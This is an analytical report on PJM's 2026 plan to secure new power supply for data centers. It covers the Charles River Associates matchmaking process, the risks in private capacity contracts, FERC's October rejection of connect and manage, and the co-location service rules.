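The first screen removes five of the nine possible pairs. The nuclear upgrade is in the wrong zone for A and B and opens too late for them. It is in the right zone for C, but 18 months late. The gas plant and the battery are in the wrong zone for C. A and B could each still buy from the gas plant or the battery.

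CRA then scores the four remaining pairs. Suppose it estimates the chance of a signed contract at 60 percent for A and the gas plant, 50 percent for A and the battery, 40 percent for B and the gas plant, and only 5 percent for B and the battery, because B has no credit rating. A score that low has much the same effect as failing a pass-or-fail test, even though credit isn't one of those tests.

If CRA dealt with A first, it would give A its best match, 300 megawatts from the gas plant. B would get the gas plant's last 100 megawatts and have to hope for the battery:

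300 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.40 + 100 × 0.05 = 225 expected megawatts

Looking at every pair together, CRA would find something better. A takes 200 megawatts from the gas plant and 100 from the battery, which leaves 200 from the gas plant for B:

200 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.50 + 200 × 0.40 = 250 expected megawatts

However, the best overall plan works only if the companies agree to it. A would rather buy everything from the gas plant, and the plant's owner would rather sell to A than to B. CRA can decide whom to introduce and what to suggest, but it can't stop A and the owner from agreeing on 300 megawatts and leaving B with 100.

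Suppose they do. A signs both of its contracts. B drops the last phase of its project during the negotiations and signs for 150 megawatts instead of 200, so 50 megawatts from the gas plant return to the pool.

C needs only capacity, so CRA can ignore location when matching it in the second round. The remaining 50 megawatts meet the gas plant's minimum and will be available before C's deadline, so C signs for them. The gas plant has sold all its capacity under three contracts of 200, 150 and 50 megawatts.

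C still lacks 100 megawatts, and the nuclear upgrade hasn't sold any of its 250. C can wait for another round in case a new supplier turns up. The upgrade's owner can also wait, or offer the capacity to PJM in the central procurement, which accepts projects that open by June 1, 2032.

### What PJM leaves to the companies

PJM and CRA don't take part in the negotiations, and PJM decided not to draft a standard contract because it thought companies would sign more deals if they could set their own terms. That may be right for a big technology company with its own energy lawyers. For smaller companies, a standard contract would have been a useful starting point, especially when several buyers share one plant. In the example, the gas plant's lender has to be satisfied with three separate contracts.

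Participants don't have to make a deal, and an introduction doesn't move a plant up the interconnection queue. PJM offered to confirm how a contract would interact with Connect and Manage, its plan to cut power to new data centers first in a shortage. FERC rejected that plan in October, which removed the main reason to ask for confirmation.

### Why PJM thought a broker would help

Companies sign such contracts without PJM's help. They can also advertise capacity in PJM's online trading system, Capacity Exchange, but few do. The April version of PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* attributes this to the listings being public and companies having to find each other. PJM promised something more "hands-on" and confidential.

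In February the American Clean Power Association, a trade group for renewable energy and storage, had asked for a transparent matching system or bulletin board rather than a confidential process, according to PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). The group wanted to match plants already in the queue, including plants that could share a site with a data center, to data centers whose plans PJM could verify. An open list would let anyone look for a partner and would make it harder for a broker to favor certain companies. But a developer that is still buying land or negotiating with a town may not want competitors to know its plans, and the little-used listings in Capacity Exchange suggest that openness alone doesn't attract many companies.

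Timing now looks like the weaker of the two benefits PJM claimed for its own involvement. Data centers would have had more reason to look for suppliers once they faced both the central procurement and Connect and Manage, but FERC has rejected Connect and Manage.

A broker's help seems more valuable for arranging deals among several companies than for pairing two. A developer can find one partner by making phone calls, but would find it much harder to discover that its plant could supply half of one data center's power and a third of another's, particularly when neither has announced its plans. A broker that holds everyone's forms can see these combinations.

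Still, CRA gives its highest scores to the pairs most likely to sign, and these are often companies that could have found each other without help. Introductions would probably make more difference to a small developer with no credit rating, but its project will tend to score badly. It will therefore be hard to tell how much the matchmaking achieved, because companies that sign a contract after CRA introduces them may not have needed the introduction.

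### Why the two tracks now overlap

The April plan put matchmaking first, which made sense because PJM couldn't know how much to buy until it had seen the contracts. But according to CRA's April timetable, the purchase would have taken another six months after matchmaking ended in March 2027.

PJM's Board decided this was too slow. In a May 19 letter, the Board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk" (quoted in Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*). She added that an earlier purchase would not rule out private contracts later.

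The spring survey gave PJM another reason to start early. Among the companies that responded, 91 percent of those with data center projects and 72 percent of suppliers said they were ready to engage immediately. PJM cited this readiness when it published the new design in the May 27 version of its *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026). CRA would begin matching in the summer, and PJM would open bidding for its own purchase in September.

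To run the matchmaking and its own purchase at the same time, PJM had to change the purpose of each. It tied its purchase to the shortfall in the 2028/2029 capacity auction, which it would know by July regardless of how the matchmaking went. The private contracts would mainly serve later growth in demand. If companies signed contracts in time, PJM could still buy less, but it no longer had to wait for them.

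The change would also have fixed a conflict between two dates. A respondent in PJM's *Stakeholder Feedback on Reliability Backstop Procurement Survey Responses* (2026) pointed out that the first data centers subject to Connect and Manage would have until February 2027 to show that they had brought their own new capacity, but under the April plan PJM wouldn't start buying until March. Those data centers would therefore have needed a private contract to avoid being first in line for power cuts. The respondent warned that independent developers who rely on project loans might be unable to use the matchmaking.

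The new schedule cut the time for negotiations from the six months PJM had originally allowed to about eight weeks. Under the July plan, CRA expected the first matches in late August, and companies had to show signed contracts by October 21 if they wanted to reduce PJM's purchase. A few companies that were already deep in negotiations might have met that deadline, but companies that CRA first introduced to each other in August had little chance.

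FERC then unintentionally gave them more time when its partial approval led PJM to postpone the bidding, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’ as country’s largest grid operator delays power*. Under the amended plan of October 29, PJM would accept bids from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM Inside Lines described the work on private contracts as "ongoing." If CRA made its first introductions on schedule, the companies it introduced first will have had about six months to negotiate before the bidding opens. PJM's schedule is now close to its April calendar, except that the matchmaking can continue after the purchase begins. CRA expected its rounds to last six to nine months, so they would end between February and May.

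### Moving between the matchmaking and PJM's purchase

CRA encourages companies to take part in both tracks. PJM set out most of the rules for moving between them in June, and the Board kept them in July:

- A supply project that hasn't signed a private contract can bid in PJM's central procurement.
- Once it has bid, it can't leave to sign a private contract unless PJM turns it down.
- If PJM turns it down, it can go back to the matchmaking.
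- If PJM selects it, CRA removes it from the matchmaking.

PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), from August, adds a rule against counting the same supply twice. A resource can't bid if it already helps reduce PJM's purchase through a private contract. The wording could exclude a plant that has sold only part of its capacity, even though CRA has been encouraging owners to split their plants among several buyers.

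The ban on leaving protects PJM from a developer that might submit a bid, use it to get a better price from a data center, and then withdraw megawatts that PJM was counting on. But the ban also interrupts negotiations. Under the August timetable, a developer that bid on the first day, September 30, might have had to wait until December 2 to learn whether it was free to sign with anyone else. Under the October plan, the wait could last from March 1 to May 10. A developer close to a deal would do better to keep negotiating and bid on the last day, if at all. The data center isn't bound by the ban, but it could lose its supplier for weeks, or permanently if PJM selects the project.

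PJM's purchase can also affect the price of a private contract. In May PJM avoided setting a maximum price in dollars, partly because it feared that a fixed number would distort private negotiations. But by July, in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), the Board had limited the average price of the offers PJM selects to $555 per megawatt-day, about 70 percent more than the latest auction price. A developer that expects PJM to pay close to $555 has little reason to accept $400 from a data center, unless the data center will also buy the plant's electricity or the developer doubts that PJM will choose its project.

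## Will data centers and power developers sign contracts?

Many data center companies and power developers say they want to sign contracts. In the spring survey, companies proposed far more new supply than data center demand, and most said they were ready to start talking. Signing is a bigger step, because a 15-year contract can commit a data center company to hundreds of millions of dollars. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a signed contract that began with an introduction from CRA.

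### What the two sides would agree to

The first choice is whether the contract covers only capacity or both capacity and energy. In a capacity-only contract, the data center company pays for the plant's accredited megawatts, and the plant's owner sells the electricity at market prices in PJM's energy market. In a combined contract, the data center company also takes the electricity or guarantees a price for it.

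The difference matters a great deal to lenders. Tenaska, a private company that develops power plants, told PJM in the spring that lenders would see uncontracted energy revenue as a risk, in comments that PJM published. Some rough arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer sells 300 accredited megawatts for 15 years at $400 per megawatt-day:

300 × $400 × 365 × 15 ≈ $657 million

If PJM accredits the plant at 79 percent, its rated output is about 380 megawatts. At BNP Paribas's figure of $3,000 per kilowatt, it would cost about $1.14 billion before interest. Payments over 15 years would total about $912 million even at $555 per megawatt-day, PJM's July limit on the average price in its own purchase. A gas plant with a capacity-only contract would therefore still need substantial energy revenue to repay its costs.

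Tenaska was objecting to the central procurement, in which PJM would buy only capacity. A private contract can cover both products, which may be its biggest advantage for a developer. According to its June slides, PJM won't impose any requirements on private contracts. However, a contract must meet PJM's rules for new supply to reduce the amount that PJM itself buys.

The price can be fixed, perhaps with an agreed annual increase, or indexed to a measure such as inflation or the cost of gas. Indexing it to the capacity auction would do little to reassure a lender, since the auction price rose from $28.92 to $333.44 in three delivery years. The companies can fix the price of capacity even if the plant also sells in the auction. If they agree on $400, the buyer pays the owner $75 when the auction price is $325, and the owner pays the buyer $50 when it is $450. In June PJM proposed to settle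 its own purchase in much the same way.

Indexing makes more sense for fuel because a gas plant's owner can't control the price of gas. A buyer that takes the electricity might agree to cover the fuel bill. CRA asks companies what kind of contract they prefer, but its published survey results cover only contract length, not pricing.

### Who bears the risk when something goes wrong

A developer usually accepts the risk of late construction, because it manages the work. The contract might require it to pay damages for each day of delay and let the buyer cancel if the plant misses a final deadline. But a finished plant may still have to wait for grid upgrades. Tenaska argued that developers shouldn't bear that risk in PJM's purchase, and it would presumably argue the same in a private negotiation. The data center can also be late, so the developer will want payments to start when the plant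 opens, even if no one is using the power yet.

Accreditation is harder to deal with because neither side controls it. A change in PJM's accreditation of existing gas plants added about 2,800 megawatts to the July auction, and a future change could reduce the total. If accreditation of the 380-megawatt plant fell from 79 to 70 percent, the plant would count for 266 megawatts instead of 300, and someone would have to replace the missing 34 megawatts or do without them.

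MAREC Action, a group that represents renewable energy developers, told PJM that it was unreasonable to expect anyone to forecast accreditation 15 years ahead. Tenaska pointed out that other buyers in the region contract for rated output instead. That shifts the risk of accreditation changes from the developer to the data center company, which might accept it for a lower price.

The American Clean Power Association argued that this risk is worse in a private contract than in PJM's purchase. PJM has a standard penalty for falling short, so a lender can calculate the worst case. In a private contract, the consequences depend on what the companies negotiated, and they may have overlooked the question.

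The data center company might also cancel its project after construction of the plant has begun. The developer could resell the capacity, but perhaps at a much lower price, so it will want a large cancellation payment or a promise that the company will keep paying. A company that isn't sure it will build its data center will want the cancellation payment to be small.

Credit support covers only some of this. In the example above, the buyer owes about $44 million a year, so a letter of credit for two years of payments would cover about $88 million of the $657 million total commitment. For the rest, the lender has to trust the buyer or a parent company that guarantees the contract.

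### What companies said in the spring

Charles River Associates received 456 submissions from 119 organizations. Twelve came from utilities, and the others described individual projects:

| | Large loads | Supply |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 47 | 397 |
| Organizations | 21 | 87 |
| Average size | About 850 MW | About 350 MW |
| Median size | About 300 MW | About 200 MW |
| Ready to engage now | 91% | 72% |
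| Contract of 15 years or more | 21% | 32% |
| 10 to 15 years | 21% | 33% |
| 5 to 10 years | 3% | 16% |
| Under 5 years | None listed | 5% |
| Flexible on length | 55% | 13% |

The supply projects totaled about 136 gigawatts. The average size of the large loads implies that they totaled about 40 gigawatts, though PJM's June slides say only that the total was more than 30.

Contract length doesn't look like a major obstacle. About two-thirds of the suppliers wanted at least ten years, and nearly all the large loads either preferred contracts that long or were flexible. The answers are not quite comparable, because CRA reported the suppliers' minimum and the large loads' preference. Companies that said they were flexible in a survey may also be less so when they are about to sign for 15 years.

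The market was less favorable to buyers than its ratio of more than three megawatts of supply per megawatt of demand suggests. The 136 gigawatts is rated output, so the accredited amount would be lower, and most of the projects were a long way from construction. Permitting was underway for 58 percent, 12 percent were still securing their sites, and 11 percent were only concepts. Just 7 percent had all their permits, and 3 percent were under construction.

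If that last 10 percent were of average size, they would amount to about 14 gigawatts, far less than the large loads wanted. (The other 9 percent were already operating, so only an expansion would count as new supply.)

The opening dates are also a problem. CRA reported that most of the supply projects aimed to open in the early 2030s. Its chart of their latest opening dates extends to 2036, while the equivalent chart for large loads ends in 2032. If a data center opened in 2028 and had signed with a plant due in 2031, it would draw on the same short supply as everyone else for three years. The contract could still get the plant built, but it wouldn't ease the shortage in 2028/2029. The power developer could offer to buy replacement capacity until the plant opened, if any were available.

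CRA described most of the large-load projects as advanced and said they wanted firm service, meaning power that PJM wouldn't cut first in a shortage. The 40 gigawatts may overstate demand, though. The forecast behind PJM's April target included only 14.9 gigawatts of new large load between 2026 and 2029. Some of the difference probably comes from later phases of very large sites, but some projects may never be built. Utilities could also submit projects on behalf of their customers, so CRA may have received the same data center twice.

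The survey is decent evidence that companies wanted introductions. It is much weaker evidence of how many would sign contracts, because answering didn't commit anyone to a deal, and a developer with a poor project had as much reason to answer as one with a good project. The companies also answered before FERC rejected Connect and Manage in October, when they still expected it to give data centers a strong reason to bring new supply.

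### The case for direct deals

A direct contract lets the two companies divide the risks to suit themselves. A technology company in a hurry might pay more for a plant that opens a year earlier, or accept some accreditation risk in return for a share of the savings if gas prices fall. PJM can't tailor its purchase like this because it has to compare many offers on the same terms.

Developers also say they lack customers. In June, Thomas (2026) argued in *In PJM, power developers are ready to build* that developers need data center contracts and transmission before they can build. Thomas is president of the PJM Power Providers Group, which represents generators and so has an interest in blaming missing customers rather than its own members.

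Independent analysts made a similar argument after PJM filed its plan in July. Julia Hoos of Aurora told Latitude Media that a developer planning a plant for 2032 would have little reason to sell in the regular capacity auction if it could sign a long contract with a data center. Brent Nelson of the consultancy Ascend Analytics said another advantage of a contract is that it pays only the new plant, while a higher auction price also pays every existing plant.

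Hoos was less confident about construction, which she considered the biggest barrier even for a plant with a guaranteed buyer. A contract can help a developer get a bank loan, but the developer still has to obtain a gas turbine.

### Will lenders accept the buyers?

The American Clean Power Association made the most detailed case against relying on private contracts. It supported the backstop with conditions but thought many of its members would be unable to use the matchmaking.

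Independent developers usually put each plant in a separate company and borrow through that company. If the plant fails, the lender can claim the plant and its revenue but nothing else the developer owns. The lender therefore looks closely at who has promised to pay. In PJM's own purchase, its settlement company pays and collects the money from electricity customers across the region. In a private deal, the buyer might be a data center developer with no public credit rating.

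The association objected to relying on even the biggest technology companies for capacity payments. Unlike utilities, these companies can't recover the cost from customers through regulated rates, and they have to weigh the payments against their other spending. The association said lenders have no established way to judge whether such a company can keep paying for 15 years.

The association also complained that PJM hadn't published a standard contract, so lenders would have to study each one individually. It objected, too, that data centers would sign largely to avoid being first in line for power cuts, but PJM wouldn't confirm that a contract qualified until later. It expected large companies that can pay for construction themselves to take part in the matchmaking, but thought independents would be unable to.

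The objection to big technology companies seems overstated. For years they have signed long-term contracts with wind and solar farms, and banks have lent against those contracts. A 15-year contract with one of these companies isn't as safe as a charge on everyone's electricity bill, but lenders can price the extra risk.

The argument is much stronger for smaller data center developers. They can offer guarantees or collateral in place of a credit rating, but these cost money, and the companies that most need them may have trouble getting them. The association suggested that PJM's settlement company could act as an intermediary between buyer and seller. That would make the contracts safer for lenders, but someone else would have to cover the loss if a data center company stopped paying.

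PJM's wish to let companies set their own terms isn't a very convincing reason to have no standard contract. A voluntary standard contract would have given independents most of what they wanted and still let companies write their own.

FERC's rejection of Connect and Manage made the complaint about power cuts more serious. In April, a lender couldn't be sure that a contract would qualify a data center for the exemption. Now there is no approved plan to be exempt from. A buyer may still sign to get the power or to avoid paying for PJM's purchase.

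A developer has to choose between PJM, which is the safer payer but buys only capacity, and a data center company, which might buy everything the plant produces but could go out of business. Developers that can find a financially strong buyer will probably prefer a private contract, and weaker data center companies will have to rely on PJM.

Some PJM members want the central procurement to serve large loads that can't secure their own contracts. Seven respondents submitted the same statement asking for this in a July poll, reported in PJM's *CIFP* (2026). They wanted those loads to sign up through a load-serving entity and provide collateral. Without strong collateral, PJM could end up buying mainly for customers that lenders had turned down.

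### Utilities that aren't ready

In states such as West Virginia and Kentucky, customers generally have to buy electricity from the local utility, so a data center can't buy power directly from an outside supplier, even if both want the deal. The utility may have to sign the contract itself and recover the cost from the data center, usually with state regulators' approval.

The 11 utilities from seven states that answered CRA's survey supported matchmaking in principle. But CRA concluded that they could not yet take part because they lacked the necessary tariffs, regulatory approvals and means of recovering costs. They also needed to change their credit and collateral rules. Estimates of how long this would take ranged from six months to more than a year.

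Counting from late May, the fastest of these utilities would not have been ready until around the end of November, and the slowest would miss the planned end of the matchmaking in spring 2027. Eleven utilities are a small sample, but their answers suggest that many early contracts will come from states where data centers can choose their supplier. PJM said in June that it was open to reviewing the process in March and extending it if necessary, which might help the other states.

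FirstEnergy owns utilities with about 6 million customers in states including Ohio, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. On an April 29 earnings call, its chief executive, Brian Tierney, said PJM's proposal could be a "step in the right direction" but opposed important parts of it. He wanted power plant developers to contract directly with the customers who would use the power, without PJM and the distribution utilities as middlemen. "The wrong people are going to end up paying with PJM in the middle," he said, according to Utility Dive.

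This criticism is fair for the central procurement but not for the matchmaking, in which PJM introduces the parties and has no further role. FirstEnergy also had its own reason to object, because the April plan would have required its utilities to recover the cost of PJM's purchase from their customers. The May switch to charging load-serving entities addressed part of the complaint but kept PJM as the intermediary.

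### What has happened since July 21

CRA stopped accepting proposals on July 21 and expected to make the first matches in late August. In early August, Utility Dive reported that the first deals might be announced that month. As of early December, PJM does not appear to have published how many proposals CRA received, how many companies it introduced or how many signed contracts.

This doesn't mean the matchmaking has failed. Companies that met in late August have had little more than three months to negotiate, and they may keep any contract they sign secret. Many of the most suitable plants may also be waiting for interconnection agreements from PJM. The American Clean Power Association said in the spring that the main group of candidates wouldn't receive theirs until early 2027, and a lender would probably want to see the agreements before lending.

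PSEG Power is one of the few companies known to have made offers, in New Jersey and elsewhere in PJM. Ralph LaRossa, chief executive of its parent, PSEG, told investors in August about "an opportunity that might present itself" but gave no details because PJM's plans, including its load forecast, were still changing. The same day, PJM cut its forecast for northern Illinois by 1.3 gigawatts in 2031 and 3.3 gigawatts in 2034 because the local utility expected fewer data centers.

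PSEG left its spending plan through 2030 unchanged, at $24 billion to $28 billion, with more than 90 percent for regulated investments. The company evidently wasn't counting on the proposals yet. Its large budget also makes it the kind of company that the American Clean Power Association expected to manage without project loans.

PSEG Power's separate talks about its existing nuclear capacity, roughly 3,760 megawatts at the start of 2026, don't count as offers of new supply. Upgrades that increase a reactor's output would count, and PSEG said it was also discussing those with customers.

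Two FirstEnergy utilities have reserved turbines for a new 1.2-gigawatt plant in West Virginia, intended mainly for data centers, and have asked for proposals for another 3 gigawatts, according to Howland (2026), in *FirstEnergy data center pipeline increases to 26 GW in Q3*. The project may well help PJM's supply, but it shouldn't count as a success for the matchmaking, because there's no public sign that CRA was involved.

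Under the June rules, a contract could reduce PJM's purchase whether CRA introduced the companies or they found each other. PJM could therefore buy much less even if the matchmaking produced no deals. The Jefferies estimate of 630 megawatts, which Howland reported, shows this more clearly because it reflects lower forecasts from utilities, not new contracts.

To credit CRA with a deal, one would want to know at least that the companies weren't already negotiating before late August, and ideally whether the plant had another likely buyer. If the developer would otherwise have sold the same capacity to PJM, CRA's introduction may have produced a better contract and moved the cost to a data center company, but it wouldn't have added a power plant. CRA's confidentiality terms allow it to publish anonymous totals that would answer the first question, but the second would be hard even for the developer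 to answer honestly.

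## Must technology companies supply their own power?

Technology companies mostly do not have to supply their own power. As of early December 2026, no PJM or federal rule requires a company to bring new supply before it opens a data center in the region. The White House and the governors expect companies to do so, and several of the largest have promised to. PJM tried to enforce this expectation with a rule that would have cut power first to new data centers that brought no new supply, but FERC rejected the rule in October.

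### The expectation and the pledge

The expectation is the weakest of these. It comes from January's Statement of Principles, and a company that ignores the Statement breaks no law.

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge is a little stronger because the companies themselves signed it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI did so at the White House on March 4, 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy the new generation their data centers need and to pay for the grid upgrades. They also promised to pay for power set aside for them whether or not they use it, and to offer their backup generators when the grid is short of power.

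The pledge is voluntary. A company that breaks it risks bad publicity and angering the White House, but PJM can't fine or disconnect the company for breaking it. The pledge also doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, including many that build data centers and rent them out.

Even a company that intends to keep its word will usually need power from another source until its new plant is ready. PJM estimates that a new power plant takes 26 to 32 months longer to develop than a large data center.

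PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) still cited the pledge to justify cutting power to data centers early, quoting the signers' commitment to "contributing to electric and community resilience." The pledge is weak support for that rule, because offering to run backup generators in an emergency is a smaller concession than agreeing to lose grid power before everyone else.

### The choice PJM's Board offered

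PJM's own policy began with a letter from its Board on January 16, the day the Statement of Principles came out. The letter ended a long consultation with PJM's members about large loads, and PJM (2026) sent it to FERC four days later. The Board said new large loads could either bring their own new generation or connect without it and accept power cuts before other customers in a shortage. PJM called the second option "connect and manage."

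The letter told PJM's staff what to work on. It didn't bind any data center.

PJM's members then spent months looking for alternatives. They voted on about two dozen proposals, and only one, a voluntary registry to match large loads with new generation, won the required supermajority, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026). The Board turned it down in July, concluding in its decision letter that a voluntary scheme wouldn't give enough assurance that anyone would buy the missing capacity (PJM, 2026).

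The Board was probably right about that. Under a voluntary scheme, a data center that pays for a new plant makes the grid more reliable for every customer, including data centers that paid nothing. Some companies would still sign up, to please politicians or to secure a price, but each would have good reason to wait for the others to sign up first.

In an August letter to state legislators, PJM (2026) wrote that large loads would have to bring their own new generation to get "firm, reliable service." A data center could still have connected without new generation, but its power would have been cut first.

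### What counts as a company's own power

A company doesn't have to own a power plant to bring its own power. PJM at first spoke of new generation and later of new capacity, a broader term, as Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) explains. The term covers several arrangements:

- **A plant on site.** The company builds a gas plant next to its data center, or pays someone else to.
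- **A plant elsewhere in PJM.** The company signs a long contract with the plant's owner, and the grid delivers the power.
- **Storage.** A new battery charges when power is plentiful and discharges when it's scarce. It helps for a few hours, so it is a poor substitute for a plant in a cold spell that lasts for days.
- **Reduced demand.** The company pays other customers to use less in a shortage, or agrees to use less itself.

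PJM would have counted accredited megawatts, so matching a data center with a plant of the same size wouldn't have been enough. Under the factors from the 2028/2029 auction, a data center with 500 megawatts of peak demand needs about 470 accredited megawatts (500 × 0.9401). A 500-megawatt gas plant accredited at 79 percent supplies only 395. The company would need a gas plant of about 595 megawatts, or a second source for the remaining 75 accredited megawatts.

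The supply also has to be new. Gayed reported that Google agreed on October 6 to buy the output of 890 megawatts of new nuclear capacity for 20 years from Constellation, the largest US owner of nuclear plants. Constellation will add the capacity by upgrading 11 reactors in Illinois, Pennsylvania and New Jersey, at a cost of more than $4.3 billion. It expects to finish the first upgrade by 2028 and the rest by the end of 2032.

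Google also signed a 15-year agreement for 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants, three-quarters of the 3,590-megawatt total. The agreement adds no supply to the region, though the income may help keep the plants open.

### Why a plant behind the meter is different

A plant is "behind the meter" if it sits on the customer's side of the meter that measures what the customer takes from the grid. Suppose a 500-megawatt data center has a 500-megawatt gas plant on its site. Under PJM's old netting rules, the plant's output could be subtracted from the data center's demand, so on paper the data center might need nothing from the grid. It would then avoid most of its capacity charges. At the latest auction price, that would save:

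500 megawatts × 0.9401 × $325 × 365 ≈ $55.8 million a year

But the data center usually stays connected so that the grid can supply it if the plant breaks down. If the plant fails on a very hot afternoon, PJM has to find 500 megawatts for which it bought no capacity, and the data center uses reserves that other customers paid for.

Now suppose the same plant is 100 miles away and the company contracts with it. PJM counts the data center's whole demand and, separately, the plant's accredited capacity. The data center's load-serving entity pays capacity and transmission charges on everything the data center uses. The plant may break down, but PJM already allowed for that when it accredited the plant and set reserves.

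On-site plants can still reduce the need for new power lines and may let a data center open before the utility finishes upgrading the local grid. But it is hard to charge the data center for backup power from the grid without also charging it for services it doesn't use.

FERC addressed this question in its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing*, issued on December 18, 2025. It was considering a complaint from Constellation, which wanted clear terms for data centers at power plants. FERC found that PJM's netting rules were no longer reasonable for large loads because they shifted costs to other customers and put reliability at risk, according to Willkie's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026). PJM had written the rules for small installations such as rooftop solar, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate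 Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. The order also limits how existing plants can withdraw from the grid to serve a data center next door.

FERC told PJM to offer three new kinds of transmission service alongside the standard one. The new services are for "co-located" load, meaning a customer physically connected to a power plant on PJM's grid.

| Service | What the data center can take from the grid | Does it pay for capacity? |
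|---|---|---|
| Standard network service | Everything it needs | Yes, on its full demand |
| Interim non-firm service | What it needs, with cuts before an emergency, until grid upgrades are finished | No |
| Firm contract demand | Up to a fixed amount, at any time | Yes, on the fixed amount |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to a fixed amount, when the grid has room and there is no emergency | No |

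Both contract demand services require a separate meter for the data center and equipment that limits how much power it can draw. If the data center in the example took 100 megawatts of firm contract demand, it would pay about $11 million a year for capacity instead of $55.8 million. But whenever its plant failed, it would have to shut down 400 megawatts of computing or run its own backup generators.

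A customer on interim service pays the full network rate and avoids only the capacity charge, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. FERC also decided that a co-located data center must pay for some services even when it isn't drawing energy. The reason, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025), is that the data center is synchronized with the grid and benefits from the plants that keep the grid stable.

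On April 16, FERC rejected parts of PJM's first attempt to write these rules, including its definition of co-located load. FERC settled more of the terms on June 18 in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), which set aside two parts of the December order, according to Blank Rome (2026). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026) explains that, under one of the changes, standard network service is no longer the only option for customers with generation behind the meter. FERC upheld its finding against netting.

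In August, PJM asked for 90 more days to complete part of the work, according to a FERC notice (2026).

These orders are binding, but they don't require anyone to build a power plant. They set what companies pay to stay connected to the grid if they choose to put a data center beside a plant.

### What PJM filed in August

PJM's attempt at a more general rule came on August 13, when it filed connect and manage at FERC under a new name, Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The plan would have worked like this:

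1. Distribution utilities report every large load to a registry, with its location, opening date, expected demand, new capacity and backup generators.
2. PJM works out how much of the new large load in each zone has no new capacity behind it. Capacity from PJM's own backstop purchase counts, as well as capacity the customer brings.
3. When supplies run dangerously low, PJM tells the affected zones to reduce demand, in proportion to their uncovered new load.
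4. States and utilities decide which customers to cut.
5. If PJM is still short, it calls on the customers it already pays to reduce their use.

PJM defined a large load as one customer with a combined peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, counting all its connections within a one-mile radius. Without the radius, a developer could have avoided the rule by splitting a 200-megawatt campus into five 40-megawatt buildings.

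Suppose PJM is 600 megawatts short, and the only uncovered new load is 2,000 megawatts in an eastern zone and 1,000 in a western one. The eastern zone would have to cut 400 megawatts and the western zone 200. A 500-megawatt data center that had brought enough capacity to cover 300 megawatts of its demand would count as 200 megawatts of uncovered load. PJM would cut only as much as the shortage required, so many uncovered data centers might keep running.

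The cuts would have started on June 1, 2027, and applied only to new load. PJM proposed to pay for the reductions, much as it pays other customers that agree to use less power. Data centers with backup generators could have switched to them to keep their computers running, but that might have meant burning a lot of diesel.

The change to the capacity auction may have mattered more than the cuts. Starting with the 2029/2030 auction, PJM would have stopped buying capacity for new large loads that didn't bring their own, so those data centers would no longer have raised the price for everyone else. In effect they would have gotten cheaper but less reliable service, which might have been a good deal for a company that can move its computing elsewhere for a few hours.

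### Why FERC said no

On October 9, FERC accepted the registry and the definition of a large load, both effective October 12. It rejected the rest, including the rules for bringing new capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected these provisions because some appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction and PJM hadn't shown that the others were reasonable and free of undue discrimination.

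The first ground is that federal law divides authority over electricity between FERC and the states. FERC regulates wholesale sales and interstate transmission, and states regulate retail sales to the customers who use the power. A data center usually buys from a utility or a retail supplier, which makes it a retail customer. In a passage Gayed quotes, FERC wrote that parts of the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed."

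PJM had tried to avoid this problem by letting states and utilities choose which customers would lose power. But it would have calculated each zone's share from uncovered new data centers alone, and it told the public that those data centers would lose power before other customers. In a zone with only one such data center, the state would have had little choice.

Whether the plan was discriminatory is less settled. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported that FERC thought it might be, which is weaker than a finding that it was. The law allows different treatment for customers whose circumstances differ, and PJM could say that new data centers are different because they are causing the shortage. But a data center that opened in May 2027 would have escaped the different treatment and an identical one that opened in June would not, though neither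 had brought any supply and both would be drawing on the same reserves.

The order complicates the auction that PJM plans to hold on December 9. PJM had intended to exclude uncovered new data centers from the auction, but the order puts them back in the forecast. The consumer advocates from five states are fighting in large part over this change.

FERC left PJM free to file a replacement, but as of early December PJM does not appear to have done so. On November 16, PJM responded to a separate order from June, one of several in which FERC told grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose new ones. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that PJM proposed to study new large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review. The other grid operators' filings covered subjects including bring-your-own-capacity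 rules, so FERC will probably have to consider the idea again.

### Who wanted what

The governors' best argument is that it's unfair for households to pay higher auction prices because of a surge in demand they didn't cause. The governors were also willing to spare data centers the cost of the backstop if they brought capacity or accepted power cuts, which is close to what PJM proposed. Their position is harder to defend now that FERC has said where PJM's authority ends. Paula Conboy, the Board's chair, had already written in July that "state action will be essential" because PJM can't assign retail costs to individual data centers. State regulators can assign those costs, and the governors appoint many of them.

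The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, opposed mandatory cuts when PJM first suggested them in 2025. Its strongest argument is that data centers should be treated like other customers. A data center pays for capacity through its supplier, as a steel mill or a hospital does, and nobody asks a new steel mill to provide a power plant. FERC's October order partly supports this argument. Still, a 1,000-megawatt campus can use as much power as a large city and open within 18 months, and PJM didn't design its auction for customers like that. Coalition members that signed the White House pledge are also in an odd position, since they would be opposing a penalty for failing to do what they promised.

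Owners of power plants tend to prefer private contracts to mandates. Gayed, who writes for investors, points out that Google signed with Constellation "without a single mandate." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Google signed three days before FERC ruled, when it still had to allow for possible cuts to uncovered data centers from June 2027. Google had also signed the pledge.

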